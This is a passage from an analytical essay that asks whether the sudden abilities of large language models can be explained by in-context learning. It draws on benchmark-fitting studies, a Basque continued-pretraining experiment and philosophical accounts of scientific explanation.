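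Parameter count alone does not determine which models do better. PaLM (62 billion parameters) beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) scored close to chance, even though PaLM used less training compute. Someone who thinks one growing capacity explains these abilities could reply that PaLM's training gave it more of that capacity.

That reply does not work for the experiments with changed labels, where Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. A single number cannot rank each model above the other. In-context learning in the broad sense must therefore consist of more than one capacity, and *c* in the illustration can stand for only one of them or for a rough average.

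A single number that averages over a model's abilities can still account for much of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted nearly the same formula to 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, giving each model one number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit accounted for 71 percent of the variation on average. Some of the errors were systematic. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while the pattern for Google's Gemini models was roughly the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number does not cleanly capture what a model can do.

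Ho and colleagues also faced the problem of not knowing how much capacity a task requires. Most models were still on the flat part of the curve for the newest and hardest benchmarks, so they think their difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are probably too high.

A good fit also does not show what the capacity is, because the formula would fit just as well if "capability" were memory or a mixture of many skills. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) found that a single dominant factor extracted from benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size, so it may show little more than that larger models tend to score higher. Kearns proposed a model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. This model explained the data more economically than the usual factor model, and it predicted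 scores on benchmarks left out of the fit better than a rival method based on scaling laws.

Berti and colleagues report similar evidence from Sun and Wang, who analysed thousands of models on a public leaderboard. Mathematical reasoning and truthfulness varied fairly independently of other abilities, and were sometimes negatively related to general reasoning. Berti and colleagues also describe a study of the Pythia models, which found that as the models grew, their answers to trivia questions followed the statistics of the training text more closely, while their answers to mathematics problems followed them less. Increasing a model's size seems to improve memory on trivia questions and generalisation on mathematics problems.

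The reduction can accommodate several capacities, because Lu and colleagues always included memory and linguistic knowledge alongside in-context learning. These other capacities are harder to reconcile with the objection. If a model can suddenly do a task because it has memorised enough facts, the emergence of in-context learning does not explain that ability.

### A test that damages in-context learning

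All this evidence comes from comparing scores. A more direct way to test premise 1 is to damage a model's in-context learning and check whether other abilities still develop. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) did this more or less by accident in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They took Llama 2, whose original training data contained almost no Basque, and continued training one version on Basque alone and another on a mixture of Basque and 20 percent English.

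They tested both versions on Basque multiple-choice questions, mostly with five examples in the prompt. To measure in-context learning separately from knowledge of Basque, they created a benchmark called Copain. Its prompts contain lists of numbers or letters without instructions. For example, given "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", the model has to work out that it should give the largest number. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model (lower perplexity is better).

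| Version of Llama 2 | Perplexity in Basque | Basque questions (guessing: 25.6%) | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 23.6 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque and English | 3.4 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Basque only | 3.6 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Basque only, original weights frozen | 3.7 | 28.0% | 39.6% |

The first two trained versions learned to predict Basque about equally well, but only the one that also saw English became much better at answering Basque questions. Its score jumped by 8 points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Copain score of the version trained without English fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. Elhady and colleagues suggest that this early loss of in-context learning prevented the later ability from emerging.

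The result compares in-context learning with a rival explanation. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and others, who trained models of three sizes and found that performance on some benchmarks began to rise sharply once loss fell below a certain value, regardless of model size. The growing capacity behind sudden abilities might therefore simply be skill at predicting text. But the two Basque models predicted Basque nearly equally well and still scored differently on the questions. That difference corresponded to a difference in in-context learning, which supports premise 1.

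This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because most of the Basque questions came with examples. A model that can't use examples may know the answer but fail to give it in the required form. Copain seems to partly measure this kind of failure. A model that picked an item from each list at random would score about 31 percent, so a model that scored 20 percent often did not answer with an item from the list.

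The larger Llama 2 model, with 13 billion parameters, is a partial counterexample. After training on Basque alone, its Copain score was 29 percent, no better than picking items at random. Its score on the Basque questions still rose from 29.5 to 35.2 percent, compared with 42.5 percent when the training data included English. Losing most of its in-context learning, as Copain measures it, limited the model's improvement on the Basque questions but did not prevent it.

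In-context learning is also not enough by itself. The last row of the table shows a version trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This version kept most of its in-context learning and predicted Basque almost as well as the others, but hardly improved on the questions. Elhady and colleagues think the method may have changed the model too little for it to learn the language properly.

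The damage to in-context learning and the missing ability could also have a common cause. By step 1,000, the weights of the model trained only on Basque had moved about 15 times as far from their starting values as those of the model that also saw English. A shift that large may have harmed both in-context learning and whatever else the questions required. Adding English during only the first tenth of training prevented the harm. This confirms that the critical damage happens early, but it doesn't show which damage matters. Elhady and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis. A better test would restore in-context learning alone and check whether the missing ability appears.

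### One unexplained thing in place of many

A broader version of the complaint in premise 3 is that science never really explains anything because it only replaces one puzzle with another. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, answered that science can reduce the number of puzzles. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, derives several separate gas laws from the motion of molecules. It does not explain why molecules move as they do, but it leaves one thing to accept instead of several. Salmon (1990) summarises the thesis as the claim that we understand the world better when we need fewer independently acceptable assumptions to explain it.

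On this view, tracing many sudden abilities to in-context learning can be progress even if in-context learning is itself emergent and nobody can explain it. Researchers would have one unexpected ability left to explain instead of dozens that seemed unconnected.

The illustration with *c* and *d* explains the sudden appearance of 14 tasks by one growing capacity and 14 demands. But if the only way to find each demand is to observe when the task appears, we have to accept 15 things instead of 14. This explanation is simpler only when the same numbers also explain other results. They do in the work of Ho and colleagues, where about 250 fitted numbers account fairly well for 1,324 scores. Someone who estimates a benchmark's difficulty from a few models can then predict roughly how others will do on it.

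How much progress it is to explain many sudden abilities by one growing capacity depends on how many separate abilities there were to begin with. *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) raises serious objections to Friedman's use of "independently acceptable", and the same difficulty arises in counting abilities. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as one ability, but someone else could count them as two and make the reduction look more impressive.

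Philip Kitcher criticised Friedman's theory and proposed a different one, which bases unification on patterns of argument (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* discusses both). For Kitcher, a good theory lets us derive many facts by reusing a few patterns, but those patterns must also restrict what we can derive. "It happened because God willed it" fits every event, so it explains none. "The task appeared because in-context learning had become powerful enough" risks being just as empty, because it would fit no matter what size the model was when the task appeared.

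Lu and colleagues' experiment with base models avoids this danger, because davinci could have kept its sudden improvements without examples but mostly did not. The explanation is much looser for instruction-tuned models. Lu and colleagues count these models' success without examples as implicit in-context learning, so removing the examples no longer tests the explanation.

Bonial and colleagues try to make the account testable for both kinds of model. They hold that models use the prompt to select relevant patterns from their training data and extrapolate from them. They say the account would be incomplete if a model could still apply a procedure to new problems after someone had altered the prompt to rule out help from those patterns. This limits what the account can explain, though it is hard to show that nothing in trillions of tokens of text could have helped. They also predict that changes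 to a prompt that preserve the meaning of the task should matter more than changes that keep the surface form but disrupt the cue for selecting the right pattern. This seems backwards, because if the cue does the selecting, disrupting it should matter more. Neither prediction gives the model size at which the ability to do a particular task will appear.

Another requirement limits how powerful the explaining capacity may be. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Imagining a little man in the head who looks at pictures doesn't explain sight either, since the little man would have to see. In *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, Sober (1982) describes how Daniel Dennett and others concluded from such cases that an explanation can use little men only if each can do less than the person they make up. That way,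 a complex capacity is explained by simpler ones.

Whether in-context learning passes this test depends on what the term means. If it means the capacity to do whatever task the prompt conveys, it is at least as powerful as the abilities it is supposed to explain. Saying that a model solves logic puzzles because it can solve the kinds of problem its prompt illustrates is close to Molière's joke, and Premise 3 is right about explanations like that.

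An induction head inside a model only matches and copies, so it is the kind of simple part that Dennett thought could combine with others to explain a complex ability. But induction heads seem to contribute little directly to few-shot tasks in larger models. Berti and colleagues describe a more promising circuit, which researchers traced in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Some heads replace the items in a pattern with abstract symbols, so that "cat, dog, cat" becomes ABA. Later heads continue the pattern in symbols, and a last group turns the predicted symbol back into a word. These later heads overlap strongly with the function-vector heads that matter for few-shot accuracy. None of the three groups can reason about patterns alone, but together they explain how a model can. So far the explanation covers only simple rules and analogies, which are very different from most of the tasks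 that Wei and colleagues listed.

Dennett's requirement may also be too strict for a first step. If we say a car can tell the time because it has a clock in the dashboard, we explain the car's ability by a part with the same ability, but we still learn where to look and what will happen if someone removes the clock. The reduction to in-context learning similarly lets us predict what base models will do without examples.

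### Abilities still to be found

A general capacity may have uses that nobody has discovered, so the LessWrong reader who discussed the 2023 preprint with Tayyar Madabushi expected better prompts to reveal more abilities in existing models. The reader concluded that people should expect AI to advance sooner than they had thought.

The threshold account supports this inference, because a clearer prompt lowers a task's demand. In the illustration, lowering the demand from 4.5 to 3.5 raises the success rate of a model with 100 billion parameters from 12 to 88 percent, as much as a tenfold increase in size would. A poor prompt can therefore make an ability seem to require a much larger model than it does. How often this happens is an empirical question, and some tasks remain hard despite prompting, as reversing the letters of a word did for GPT-3.

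Tayyar Madabushi replied that the results gave no reason to expect models to plan or reason independently of what their prompts ask them to do. He acknowledged other dangers, such as how easily people can use the models to produce fake news. His reply addresses the fear that a model will develop aims of its own, but the reader had mainly argued that users would find more abilities. Both can be right, because a model that never acts without a prompt can still do something unforeseen when a person finds the right prompt.

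He also said that the tasks models can solve are not really emergent, and that any new ones people found would not be either. The prediction about new tasks goes further than the evidence, because nobody has tested them yet. Under Lu and colleagues' own method, researchers would have to test a base model on each new ability without giving it examples.
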